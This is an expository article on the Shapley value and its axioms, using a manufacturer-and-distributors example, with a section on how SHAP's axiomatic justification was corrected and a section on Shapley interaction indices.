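# The axioms of the Shapley value and their use for attribution in hierarchies

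## Games, contributions and the Shapley formula

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the worth of a joint result among the participants who produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how their members may share the proceeds. Each participant receives the average of what they add when they join those already present, taken over every order in which the participants could join. Economists use the rule to divide profits and shared costs, and machine learning researchers use it to estimate how much each input contributed to a predictive model's output.

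Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, framed the problem as one of evaluation. Game theory assumes that players can judge what any prospect is worth to them. Having to play a game is itself a prospect, so the theory needs a way to assign it a number. Later work more often treats the same numbers as a fair division of a payoff, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) does.

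### Players and worth

A player is anything that receives credit. Players can be people or firms, but they need not be agents. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists training examples, input features, data sources and model components among the units to which researchers assign contributions.

A game consists of a finite set N of n players and a worth function v. For every set S of players, the number v(S) is the worth that the members of S produce when nobody else takes part, and the empty set has worth 0. Game theorists call S a coalition and v the characteristic function. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the input features of a predictive model as the players and define v(S) as the prediction when only the features in S are available.

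Shapley adopted three assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory. Utility is objective and players can transfer it to one another, as they can money; games are cooperative; and the characteristic function represents a game adequately. The third assumption is strong because it implies that two situations with the same worth for every set of players receive the same division, even if the players belong to rival firms in one and all answer to a single manager in the other.

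Take a manufacturer, player 1, and two distributors, players 2 and 3. The manufacturer earns 6 by selling from its own premises. The distributors have nothing to sell without the manufacturer, so they earn 0 separately and 0 as a pair. The manufacturer and distributor 2 earn 18 together, the manufacturer and distributor 3 earn 10, and all three earn 34. With v(12) as shorthand for the worth of the set {1, 2}, the whole game is:

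v(1) = 6, v(2) = v(3) = v(23) = 0, v(12) = 18, v(13) = 10, v(123) = 34.

An attribution rule turns a worth function into one number per player. Game theorists call such a rule a value, hence the name "Shapley value". The simplest rule credits each player with its solo worth. Here that gives 6, 0 and 0, which leaves 28 of the 34 unassigned. Another simple rule, leave-one-out, credits each player with the loss its departure would cause, which is v(all players) − v(all but that player). The manufacturer then gets 34 − 0 = 34, distributor 2 gets 34 − 10 = 24 and distributor 3 gets 34 − 18 = 16. These sum to 74, more than twice the 34 available, because the rule credits the same joint gain in full to several players.

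### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley's rule avoids both errors by adding the players one at a time. The marginal contribution of player i to a set S is v(S with i) minus v(S), the amount that i adds by joining S. Suppose the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3. The manufacturer, player 1, raises the worth from 0 to 6, distributor 2 raises it to 18, and distributor 3 raises it to 34. Their contributions are 6, 12 and 16, which must sum to 34 because each step starts at the worth where the previous one ended.

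A single order gives an arbitrary result, however. Distributor 2 adds 12 if it arrives between the other two in this way, 24 if it arrives last, and nothing if it arrives before the manufacturer. The worth function contains no information about who came first, so the rule gives all orders equal weight. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
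|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 60 | 36 |
| Average | 18 | 10 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 18, 10 and 6. They sum to 34 because every row does.

Writing out all the orders soon becomes hopeless, since n players have n! of them (n! is the product n × (n−1) × … × 1). But many orders yield the same marginal contribution. What player i adds depends only on which players are already there, and the sequence in which they came makes no difference. So fix a set S of s players that does not contain i, and count the orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in s! sequences. Player i comes next. The remaining n − s − 1 players can follow in (n − s − 1)! sequences. That makes s!(n − s − 1)! orders out of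 n!, and the Shapley value of player i is therefore

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, the empty set included.

With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other player, and 1/3 for the set of both others. For the manufacturer this gives 6/3 + 18/6 + 10/6 + 34/3 = 18, as in the table.

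Liu and colleagues write the same weight as 1 / (n × C(n−1, s)), where C(n−1, s) is the number of sets of size s among the other n − 1 players. This is the probability that the players in front of player i in the queue are exactly a given set of size s. Player i is equally likely to occupy any of the n places, and once its place is fixed, every set of the right size is equally likely to stand in front of it.

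In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". "At random" can be read in more than one way. If every set of other players is equally likely, whatever its size, the result is a different rule, the Banzhaf value. In the example, each player then has four sets to join, each with weight 1/4. The manufacturer gets (6 + 18 + 10 + 34)/4 = 17, distributor 2 gets (0 + 12 + 0 + 24)/4 = 9 and distributor 3 gets (0 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 5. The total is 31, which leaves 3 units unallocated. Liu and colleagues call an average of marginal contributions a semivalue if its weights depend only on the size of the set joined, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues.

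The formula avoids going through all n! orders but still requires the worth of up to 2ⁿ sets, which is over a billion for 30 players. In machine learning, finding the worth of one set can require retraining a model on part of its data. Practitioners therefore usually estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of sets or orders, which introduces sampling error in addition to any problems with the rule itself.

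### Dividends

A second way to reach 18, 10 and 6 shows more clearly how the rule divides joint gains. It starts from unanimity games, the simplest games in which cooperation matters. For a fixed nonempty set T of players, the unanimity game on T is worth 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T do not affect its worth.

In such a game, the worth stays at 0 as players arrive until the last member of T appears, and then it jumps to 1. That last member contributes 1 and everyone else contributes 0. Each of the t members of T arrives last among them in 1/t of the orders, so the Shapley value is 1/t for each member of T and 0 for every other player.

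Unanimity games matter because every other game is a weighted sum of them. John Harsanyi proved in 1959, as *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) recounts, that the weights exist and that only one set of weights will do. They are now known as Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a set is the part of its worth that none of its smaller subsets accounts for, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the definition in a form that one can compute from the bottom up:

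d(S) = v(S) − (the sum of d(T) over all nonempty sets T that are smaller than S and lie inside it).

The dividend of a single player is that player's solo worth. The equation then determines the dividends of pairs, then those of triples, and so on. Each step has exactly one solution, so the weights are unique.

In the example the manufacturer alone has a dividend of 6. The pair {1, 2} is worth 18, of which 6 was there already, so its dividend is 12. The pair {1, 3} has 10 − 6 = 4. The distributors have 0, singly and as a pair. For all three players the dividend is 34 − 6 − 12 − 4 = 12: this is the gain that appears only when the manufacturer has both distributors at once. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set:

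| Set | Worth | Dividend | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| {1, 2} | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 | – |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 4 | 2 | – | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 34 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 34 | 18 | 10 | 6 |

The agreement with the first table holds for every game. Marginal contributions are differences of worths, so when one game is a weighted sum of others, a player's marginal contributions in it are the same weighted sum of the player's marginal contributions in the others, and so are their averages. The game above is 6 times the unanimity game on {1}, plus 12 times the one on {1, 2}, plus 4 times the one on {1, 3}, plus 12 times the one on all three players. In the unanimity game on a set T of t players, each member's Shapley value is 1/t, so a dividend d(T) adds d(T)/t to each member's value. The Shapley value φᵢ(v) is therefore the sum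 of d(T)/t over all sets T that contain i.

The two tables also agree row by row. In any one order of arrival, a set's whole dividend goes to the member who arrives last and completes the set. In the order 1, 2, 3, distributor 2 completes {1, 2} and receives 12, while distributor 3 completes both {1, 3} and the full set and receives 4 + 12 = 16. Averaging over all orders divides each dividend equally among the set's members. Leave-one-out instead gives every member of a set the whole dividend, so its total is 6 + 2 × 12 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 12 = 74.

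Some games are much easier to solve in this form. Suppose an owner supplies capital without which there is no profit, and each of m workers adds p to the profit once the owner is there. The only sets with a nonzero dividend are the m pairs of the owner and one worker, each with dividend p. Splitting each dividend equally gives every worker p/2 and the owner mp/2, without considering the orders in which m + 1 people might arrive.

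Sharing each dividend equally is one of many ways to distribute the whole total. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of divisions, the Harsanyi set, which split each dividend among the members of its set in any nonnegative proportions that sum to one. All of them distribute exactly v(N), because the dividends sum to v(N). One member of the family gives every dividend in the example to the manufacturer, for a result of 34, 0 and 0. The requirement that nothing be left over therefore does little to single out Shapley's rule, and anyone defending the rule has to explain why the members of a set should share its dividend equally.

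Dividends can be negative when players duplicate one another. Suppose two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a matching pair is worth 1. Each of the two possible matching pairs has a dividend of 1. All three people together can still make only one pair, so the dividend of the full set is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and dividing it equally subtracts 1/3 from each person's share. The owner of the left-hand glove receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the other two receive 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

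The signs of the dividends affect whether players would accept the division. A division lies in the core when every set of players receives at least what it could earn on its own. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* notes that the Shapley value lies in the core if no dividend is negative. The manufacturer and distributor 2, for instance, together receive 28 and could earn only 18 by leaving. In the glove game, the owner of the left-hand glove and one partner receive 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, although they could sell their pair for 1, so the Shapley value does not in general guarantee that players will want to stay together.

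The usual defence of the Shapley value rests on axioms, conditions that any acceptable attribution should meet. The literature contains two different lists of four. Liu and colleagues name efficiency (the attributions sum to the worth of all players together), symmetry, linearity and the null-player property, and describe the Shapley value as the only rule that satisfies them. This list justifies a way of dividing worth among single players. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) instead gives linearity, symmetry, dummy and a recursive axiom, which ties the interaction of a set of players to attributions in smaller games. These axioms justify the Shapley interaction index, which gives each set of players a number for how much they gain or lose by acting together. For a set of one player, the index equals the Shapley value.

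## The four axioms that single out the Shapley value

The case for splitting each dividend equally, as the Shapley value does, is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms: linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. Below, ψ is any attribution rule, ψᵢ(v) is the amount it gives player i in the game v, and φ is the Shapley value. All games have the same set of players N.

### What each axiom requires

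Linearity relates the attributions in different games to one another. For games v and w and any numbers a and b, let av + bw be the game in which each set S has the worth a·v(S) + b·w(S). A rule is linear if, for every player i,

ψᵢ(av + bw) = a·ψᵢ(v) + b·ψᵢ(w).

Suppose the manufacturer and its distributors sell two products whose markets do not affect each other. Under a linear rule, dividing the profits product by product gives each firm the same amount as dividing the combined profits once. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, illustrates linearity with a cricket match in which winning the toss leads to one game and losing it leads to another. Under linearity, a player's expected payoff before the toss equals the probability-weighted average of the player's payoffs in the two games.

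Many texts require only additivity, the case a = b = 1. Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, shows that additivity already implies linearity for rational multiples. For example, tripling a game must triple each player's value, and taking a third of the game must give a third of the value. Irrational multiples need a separate assumption, which the uniqueness proof below does not use. Additivity is often called linearity, as in the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

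One reason to reject linearity is that the right way to share a gain may depend on the rest of the game. Suppose two partners divide joint gains in proportion to what each earns alone. In one business they earn 1 and 3 alone and gain another 4 by cooperating, so they receive 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 3 = 6. In another they earn 3 and 1 alone and gain nothing by cooperating. Across the two businesses they receive 5 and 7. If they merge the accounts, each earns 4 alone, so they split the gain of 4 equally and each receives 6. Linearity rules out this kind of proportional division, which is familiar in business, because it requires the totals to be the same whether or not the accounts are merged.

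Symmetry requires that interchangeable players receive the same payoff, ψᵢ(v) = ψⱼ(v). Players i and j are interchangeable if they make the same contributions, meaning that v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither of them. Some authors use a stronger form, in which each player must keep the same payoff when the players are renamed. The stronger form implies the weaker one, because exchanging the names of two interchangeable players does not change the worth function.

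Under symmetry, as Casajus puts it, only the modelled properties of the players matter. Two distributors may have identical sales figures even though one went into debt to open its shop, and the worth function v does not include that debt. Anyone who thinks the debt is relevant can reject symmetry, or keep it and argue that v was the wrong function.

A dummy player adds its solo worth to every set it joins, so that v(S with i) − v(S) = v(i) for every S without i. The dummy axiom requires ψᵢ(v) = v(i) for such a player. A null player is a dummy whose solo worth is 0, and the null-player axiom requires only that null players receive 0. Terminology varies. Narahari, for example, uses "dummy" for a player who adds nothing.

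The null-player axiom is strictly weaker than the dummy axiom, since a rule that gives everyone 0 in every game satisfies the first and violates the second. Under linearity and efficiency, however, the two are equivalent. If i is a dummy in v, then v is the sum of two games: v(i) times the unanimity game on {i}, and a remainder in which i adds nothing to any set. Player i gets 0 in the remainder. In the other game everyone else is a null player, so i gets v(i) by efficiency. By linearity, i therefore gets v(i) in v.

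Casajus observes that the null-player axiom rules out solidarity with unproductive players. Families and health insurance funds practise such solidarity deliberately, so a theory of fair division can be challenged for forbidding it. The objection is much weaker when the aim is to describe how much each part contributed to a result, because a part that made no difference contributed nothing.

Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(N), so the players divide all of v(N) and receive no outside subsidy. Casajus doubts that the axiom makes sense when cooperation does harm. In his example, two players earn 2 each on their own and 3 together. An efficient rule divides 3 between them, although they could have 4 by staying apart. Efficiency suits a division of money, which has to match the money available, better than it suits players' private estimates of what taking part is worth to them,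 which need not sum to v(N).

### Why Shapley needed only three

Shapley's paper of 1953 contains three axioms, because one of them does the work of both efficiency and the null-player axiom. It uses the notion of a carrier. A set D is a carrier of v if v(S) = v(S ∩ D) for every set S, where S ∩ D consists of the members of S who belong to D. Players outside a carrier add nothing to any set. The carrier axiom requires that, for every carrier D,

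the sum of ψᵢ(v) over the members of D = v(D).

The set N of all players is always a carrier, and applying the axiom to D = N gives efficiency. If player i is null, then N without i is also a carrier, and its worth is also v(N). The payoffs therefore have the same sum with or without player i's payoff, so player i gets 0, as the null-player axiom requires.

Conversely, given efficiency and the null-player axiom, everyone outside a carrier D receives 0, so the members of D share v(N) = v(N ∩ D) = v(D). The carrier axiom is therefore equivalent to those two axioms together. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry lists the carrier axiom under the heading "efficiency", so a reader who takes that word in its modern sense would wrongly conclude that the list omits the null-player condition.

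### The Shapley formula satisfies all four

The proof is easiest with φᵢ(v) as the average of player i's marginal contributions over all n! orders of arrival.

The dividend form already relied on linearity. In the game av + bw, a player's contributions are a times those in v plus b times those in w, so the same holds for their average.

A dummy player i contributes v(i) in every order, so its average contribution is v(i). For a null player, that average is 0.

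For efficiency, the contributions within any single order sum to v(N), because the intermediate worths cancel, and so the averages sum to v(N) too.

Casajus proves symmetry by pairing each order with the one obtained by swapping two interchangeable players, i and j. The proof relies on the fact that i's contribution in the original order equals j's contribution in the paired order.

Suppose i comes before j in the original order, and let K be the set of players before i. In the matching order, K is also the set of players before j. Player i contributes v(K with i) − v(K) in the original order, and player j contributes v(K with j) − v(K) in the matching order. These amounts are equal because i and j are interchangeable.

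If i stands behind j, let K be the set of players ahead of i, except j. Player i contributes v(K with i and j) − v(K with j), and in the matching order player j contributes v(K with i and j) − v(K with i). These are equal for the same reason. Together, the matching orders are the same n! orders, so the contributions of i and j have the same total and the same average.

### No other rule does

Suppose a rule ψ satisfies the four axioms. Any game v is a sum of the games d(T)·u_T, where u_T is the unanimity game on T and d(T) is the dividend of T. The axioms determine what ψ must do in each of these games:

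1. Players outside T add nothing to any set, so each receives 0.
2. The members of T receive d(T) altogether, by efficiency.
3. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so all t of them receive the same amount, which must be d(T)/t.
4. By linearity, ψᵢ(v) is the sum of d(T)/t over all sets T that contain i.

That sum is the Shapley value in its dividend form, so ψ = φ.

For the three firms, the parts are 6·u_{1}, 12·u_{12}, 4·u_{13} and 12·u_{123}, and the only division that satisfies the axioms is 18, 10 and 6. Additivity is enough because Step 4 only adds games together, and the earlier steps apply directly to any multiple d(T).

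Narahari proves the same result using linear algebra. A game with n players is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty set of players, and the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games form a basis for all such lists. A linear rule's results on the unanimity games therefore determine its results on every game.

The proof applies the axioms to games that the firms don't play. The firms face the game v, and they may have no opinion about how to divide the proceeds of 12·u_{12}. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that one needs to accept the axioms only for a much narrower range of games. A subgame of v counts only the members of some set R, so each set S has the worth v(S ∩ R). The axioms fix the division of v even when they apply only to games built from the subgames of v by adding and subtracting.

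So few games suffice because subtracting subgames yields every dividend term. For example, the subgame on {1, 2} is 6·u_{1} + 12·u_{12} and the subgame on {1} is 6·u_{1}, so their difference is 12·u_{12}, the game that the proof needs. Someone who objects to comparing unrelated businesses can therefore still accept the proof if they accept the axioms for parts of their own business and for differences between those parts.

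### Building the formula one axiom at a time

The dividend proof is short but shows little of what each axiom contributes. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examines the axioms one at a time and shows how they lead to the Shapley value.

Linearity alone makes each player's attribution a weighted sum of worths, ψᵢ(v) = Σ c(S)·v(S), summed over all nonempty sets S. The weights c(S) may differ from player to player but are the same in every game. They need not be related to contributions. For example, the rule that gives every player v(N)/n is linear, with a weight of 1/n for the set N and 0 for all others.

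The dummy axiom brings in marginal contributions. Take a nonempty set S without player i, and consider the game in which S and "S with i" are each worth 1 and every other set is worth 0. Player i adds nothing to any set in this game and must receive 0, so c(S) + c(S with i) = 0. The weights of the two sets are opposites, and their terms combine into a multiple of a difference. With p(S) as a new name for c(S with i), the rule becomes

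ψᵢ(v) = Σ p(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum now runs over all sets S without i, including the empty set. Only the null-player form was necessary for this. The full dummy axiom adds that the weights p(S) sum to 1, as one sees from the unanimity game on {i}, where player i contributes 1 to every set and must receive 1.

Some of these weights may still be negative. For example, with two players, a weight of 2 on joining nobody and −1 on joining the other player satisfies all the conditions so far. A further condition rules out negative weights by requiring that no player receive a negative amount if adding members never lowers the worth of a set. Liu and colleagues call the resulting rules probabilistic values. One can read p(S) as the probability that player i arrives to find exactly the members of S already there.

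The renaming form of symmetry implies that a player's weight for a set depends only on the number s of players already present, and that the same weights p_s apply to every player. Let S be a set without i, and let R be a set of the same size without j. Some renaming of the players turns i into j and S into R, so i's weight for S must equal j's weight for R.

Semivalues are the rules that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, except possibly efficiency, and have no negative weights. Neyman, Dubey and Weber (1981), in *Value Theory without Efficiency*, define them as symmetric, positive linear rules that leave additive games fixed. In an additive game, each set is worth the sum of its members' solo worths, and a rule leaves the game fixed if it gives each player its solo worth.

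Efficiency then settles the weights. Add up ψᵢ(v) over all players and see how often each worth occurs. The worth v(N) occurs once for each player, with weight p_{n−1}, when that player joins all the others. The total has to equal v(N), hence

n × p_{n−1} = 1.

For a smaller nonempty set S of s players, v(S) occurs with weight +p_{s−1} for each of the s members, who complete the set by joining it, and with weight −p_s for each of the n − s outsiders, who start from it. These terms must cancel, so

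s × p_{s−1} = (n − s) × p_s.

With three players, the first equation gives p_2 = 1/3. The second gives p_1 = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and then p_0 = 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. These are the weights that produced 18, 10 and 6. For n players the solution is Shapley's formula, p_s = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. None of the weights is negative, and they sum to 1 over all the coalitions a player can join. So in this derivation too, the null-player axiom can replace the dummy axiom, and the condition against negative payoffs is unnecessary.

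### What happens when one axiom goes

An axiom is redundant if the others imply it. A rule that violates one axiom and satisfies the rest shows that the axiom is not redundant. Casajus gives such a rule for each axiom in the null-player form of the list. For efficiency, he uses the rule that gives everyone 0. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, which people use in practice, also violate efficiency and satisfy the other axioms.

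| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 17 | 9 | 5 | 31 | Efficiency |
| Leave-one-out | 34 | 24 | 16 | 74 | Efficiency |
| Contributions in the order 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 34 | Symmetry |
| Equal split | 11⅓ | 11⅓ | 11⅓ | 34 | Null player |
| Equal split among non-null players | 11⅓ | 11⅓ | 11⅓ | 34 | Linearity |

Leave-one-out is a semivalue like the Banzhaf value, but it puts all its weight on the case where a player joins all the others. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a set of t players the fraction 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ of the set's dividend. It therefore distributes the dividends of single players and pairs in full, but only three quarters of the dividend of a triple. The triple in the example has a dividend of 12, and the missing 3 is a quarter of it. Leave-one-out can err in the other direction, by crediting too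 much. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, point to a game in which the full set of players is worth 1 and every smaller set is worth 0. Every player is essential in this game, so leave-one-out credits each of the n players with the entire 1.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values by 34/31 makes them sum to 34, and the firms then receive about 18.6, 9.9 and 5.5. But the factor depends on the game, so the rescaled rule is no longer linear, and the factor does not exist when the Banzhaf values sum to 0.

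Crediting each player with its contribution in one fixed order satisfies every axiom except symmetry. No two firms in the example are interchangeable, so the table does not show the violation, but renaming the firms does. If the distributors swap numbers, the firm that was distributor 2 comes last and receives 24 instead of 12, although its business has not changed. Casajus uses another rule that violates symmetry, which gives each player a fixed positive weight and splits every dividend in proportion to the weights. If the manufacturer has weight 2 and each distributor has weight 1, the result is 22⅔, 7 and 4⅓. Such a rule could suit parties who accept that one of them has a stronger claim for reasons outside the worth function.

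An equal split of v(N) gives a share to players who add nothing. All three firms in the example contribute something to some set, so the violation again appears only in a different game. If a fourth firm joins and adds nothing to any set, each of the four receives 8.5.

If the equal split excludes null players, it satisfies every axiom except linearity, so it must agree with the Shapley value in each game d(T)·u_T. In the example, applying this rule to the four parts separately and adding the results gives the players 18, 10 and 6, whereas applying it to the whole game gives each player 11⅓.

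For the list with the full dummy axiom, the last example needs to change, because an equal split among non-null players can give a dummy something other than its solo worth. A rule that gives each dummy its solo worth and divides the rest equally among the other players violates only linearity. The other examples need no change.

### Young's route without linearity

Linearity is the axiom with the least obvious connection to fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaces linearity and the null-player axiom with a condition on marginal contributions. A rule is strongly monotonic if ψᵢ(v) ≥ ψᵢ(w) whenever player i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in v as in w. In a firm with such a rule, nobody's pay would fall when their contributions rise. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with this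 property.

Strong monotonicity builds on a weaker condition from Nimrod Megiddo. Under this condition, if two games differ only in the worth of all players together, no player should receive less in the game where that worth is larger. Megiddo found that the nucleolus, another well-known division rule, violates even this condition.

Young's proof uses strong monotonicity only to conclude that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games must receive the same amount in both. Casajus calls this property marginality. The example shows how marginality, symmetry and efficiency lead to the Shapley value without linearity.

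In the game 12·u_{123}, the three firms are interchangeable, so each must receive 4. Distributor 3 contributes nothing to the game 12·u_{12}, so adding that game leaves its marginal contributions unchanged and it still receives 4. The total is now 24, which leaves 20 for the manufacturer and distributor 2. These two are interchangeable, so each receives 10.

In the full game, distributor 2 contributes 0 on its own, 12 to the manufacturer, 0 to distributor 3 and 24 to both. It makes the same contributions in the game just solved, so by marginality it receives 10 here as well. The same reasoning applied to 4·u_{13} + 12·u_{123}, whose total is 16, gives 4 to distributor 2 and 6 to each of the others, so distributor 3 receives 6 in the full game. By efficiency, the manufacturer receives the remaining 34 − 10 − 6 = 18.

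The general proof is by induction on the number of sets with a nonzero dividend, as Casajus suggests. If no set has one, every set is worth 0, all players are interchangeable, and each gets 0. Otherwise, if a player is missing from at least one of the sets with a nonzero dividend, deleting that set's term from the game leaves the player's marginal contributions unchanged. The player therefore gets the same payoff as in the smaller game, which is already solved. Players who belong to all of the sets are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally. The Shapley value meets the same conditions at each stage, so it gives the same payoffs. Young's own argument is longer because he works with superadditive games, in which separate sets of players never lose by joining forces, and deleting a term may leave a game that is not superadditive.

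Young's marginality condition is weaker than the two axioms it replaces, linearity and the null-player axiom, which together imply it. If player i makes the same contributions in v and w, then i is a null player in v − w and receives 0 there, so by linearity i receives the same payoff in v and w. The converse fails because a rule that gives every player the square of its solo worth satisfies marginality but is not linear. Marginality forces a rule to be linear only in combination with symmetry and efficiency.

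Rejecting linearity is therefore not enough to avoid the Shapley value. A critic who keeps symmetry and efficiency has to let a player's payoff depend on parts of the game that don't involve that player. For example, the equal split among non-null players gives distributor 2 a payoff of 8 in the game 12·u_{12} + 12·u_{123} but 11⅓ in the full game, because the manufacturer also sells from its own premises and has further business with distributor 3. Some people will find that unobjectionable, and companies that pay every employee a bonus out of total profit do much the same.

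### Lundberg and Lee's version for models

Young's theorem is also the basis of the best-known axiomatic argument for Shapley values in machine learning. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which explains a single output of a predictive model by giving each input feature a number. They claimed that only one such explanation satisfies three conditions, which they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They left out symmetry because, they said, consistency implies it. Their paper does not fully prove the claim. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a full proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* and finds that the claim needs correcting.

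SHAP reduces an input to a list of features, each of which is present or absent. The model's output with only the features in S present serves as the worth of S, except that the output with no features present, the baseline, need not be 0. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the attributions to sum to the model's output, which is efficiency once the baseline is subtracted. Consistency is the same condition as strong monotonicity. Missingness gives 0 to any feature that is absent from the input being explained. Such a feature is not a player in the game, so missingness differs from the null-player axiom, which applies to players that take part but make no difference.

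To show that symmetry is needed, van Batenburg applies the fixed-order rule from the table to a model, switching off the present features in a fixed order and crediting each with the resulting drop in output. The drops sum to the output minus the baseline, so local accuracy holds. Absent features get 0 by definition. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, and consistency holds too. But symmetry fails for a model with two features whose output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, yet the rule gives 2 to the one it switches off first and 1 to the other. Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in which Lundberg and Lee exchange two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

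Adding symmetry to the list does not immediately repair the theorem. Lundberg and Lee left open whether the axiom compares all features or only those present, and van Batenburg shows that comparing all features leads to a contradiction. Suppose a model has two features and outputs 0 with neither present, 1 with either one and 2 with both. If only feature 1 is present, missingness gives feature 2 an attribution of 0. The features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires feature 1 to get 0 as well, but local accuracy requires it to get 1.

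The formula attached to the claim has a related fault. It sums over sets of present features, but its weights are based on the total number of features. In van Batenburg's example, two of three features are present, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one and 2 with both. The formula gives each present feature 1/2, for a total of 1, but local accuracy requires 2.

Van Batenburg's repair limits symmetry, consistency and the formula to the features that are present. With this restriction, local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency uniquely determine the Shapley values. The proof applies Young's theorem to a game whose players are the present features and whose worth function is the model's output minus the baseline. In the example, each present feature now gets 1. The correction changes only the argument for using the ordinary Shapley formula in these games. Anyone who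 defends SHAP by its axioms has to justify the equal treatment of interchangeable features as a separate assumption.

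## Recursivity and the interaction between players

One number per player cannot show whether players help or hinder one another. Suppose the pair is worth 2 in each of three two-player games. In the first, each player is worth 1 alone, so cooperation changes nothing. In the second, each is worth 0 alone, so they need each other. In the third, each is worth 2 alone, so whoever joins second adds nothing. The Shapley value gives each player 1 in all three games, which is enough to divide the 2 but not to decide whether the players are better off together or apart.

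The difference v(12) − v(1) − v(2) separates the three games: it is 0 in the first, 2 in the second and −2 in the third. With more players it also matters who else is there. In the example of the manufacturer and its two distributors, the manufacturer and distributor 2 gain 18 − 6 − 0 = 12 by working together when distributor 3 is absent. When distributor 3 is present, the manufacturer alone would raise the worth from 0 to 10, distributor 2 alone would leave it at 0, and the two together raise it to 34. Their gain is then 34 − 10 − 0 = 24. For players i and j and a set T that contains neither, the general expression is

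Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This is also the amount by which i's presence raises j's marginal contribution to T. If it is positive, the two players complement each other when they join T, and if it is negative, they duplicate each other.

Larger sets need one more step of the same kind. The interaction of S and a further player k is the change that k makes to the interaction within S:

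Δ_{S with k}(T) = Δ_S(T with k) − Δ_S(T).

For all three firms, with T empty, this gives 24 − 12 = 12, the dividend of the full set. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, warn that a 0 for three players means only that no player affects how the other two interact. Those two may still depend heavily on each other, so the 0 should not be read as an absence of interaction.

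To get one number for each set S, one has to average Δ_S(T) over the sets T. Fujimoto and his co-authors credit Guillermo Owen with probably the first such average for pairs. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to sets of any size. The result is the Shapley interaction index,

I(S) = Σ [t!(n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] × Δ_S(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T of players outside S. For a single player it is the Shapley value. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the weights by means of a random order of arrival: glue the members of S together into one player, let everyone arrive at random, and evaluate Δ_S at the set of players who came before the glued one. Distributor 3 arrives before the glued pair {1, 2} in half of the orders, so the pair's interaction is (12 + 24)/2 = 18.

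Because the index averages a pair's interaction over coalitions, positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, so that any two or more members are worth 1 and fewer are worth 0. Two members need each other when the third is absent, so their interaction is 1. When the third is present, either one suffices and their interaction is −1. The index for the pair is therefore 0. Dhamdhere and his co-authors find the same 0 for every pair in larger majority games and consider it a defect. When all players are interchangeable, the terms for successive sizes of T cancel, leaving the last player's contribution minus the first player's, with the difference divided by n − 1. Both contributions are 0 in a majority game.

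### The axioms for sets of players

An interaction index assigns a number I(S; v) to every nonempty set S of players in every game v. When S contains only one player, that number is the player's value. Roubens and Grabisch (1999) derived such indices from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*.

Three of their axioms carry over from single players with little change. Linearity requires the index of every set to be linear in the game. Symmetry requires the index to stay the same when the players are renamed. The dummy axiom requires a dummy player's own value to be its solo worth, and any larger set that contains a dummy to have an interaction of 0. The second requirement is reasonable because a dummy adds the same amount whoever else is present.

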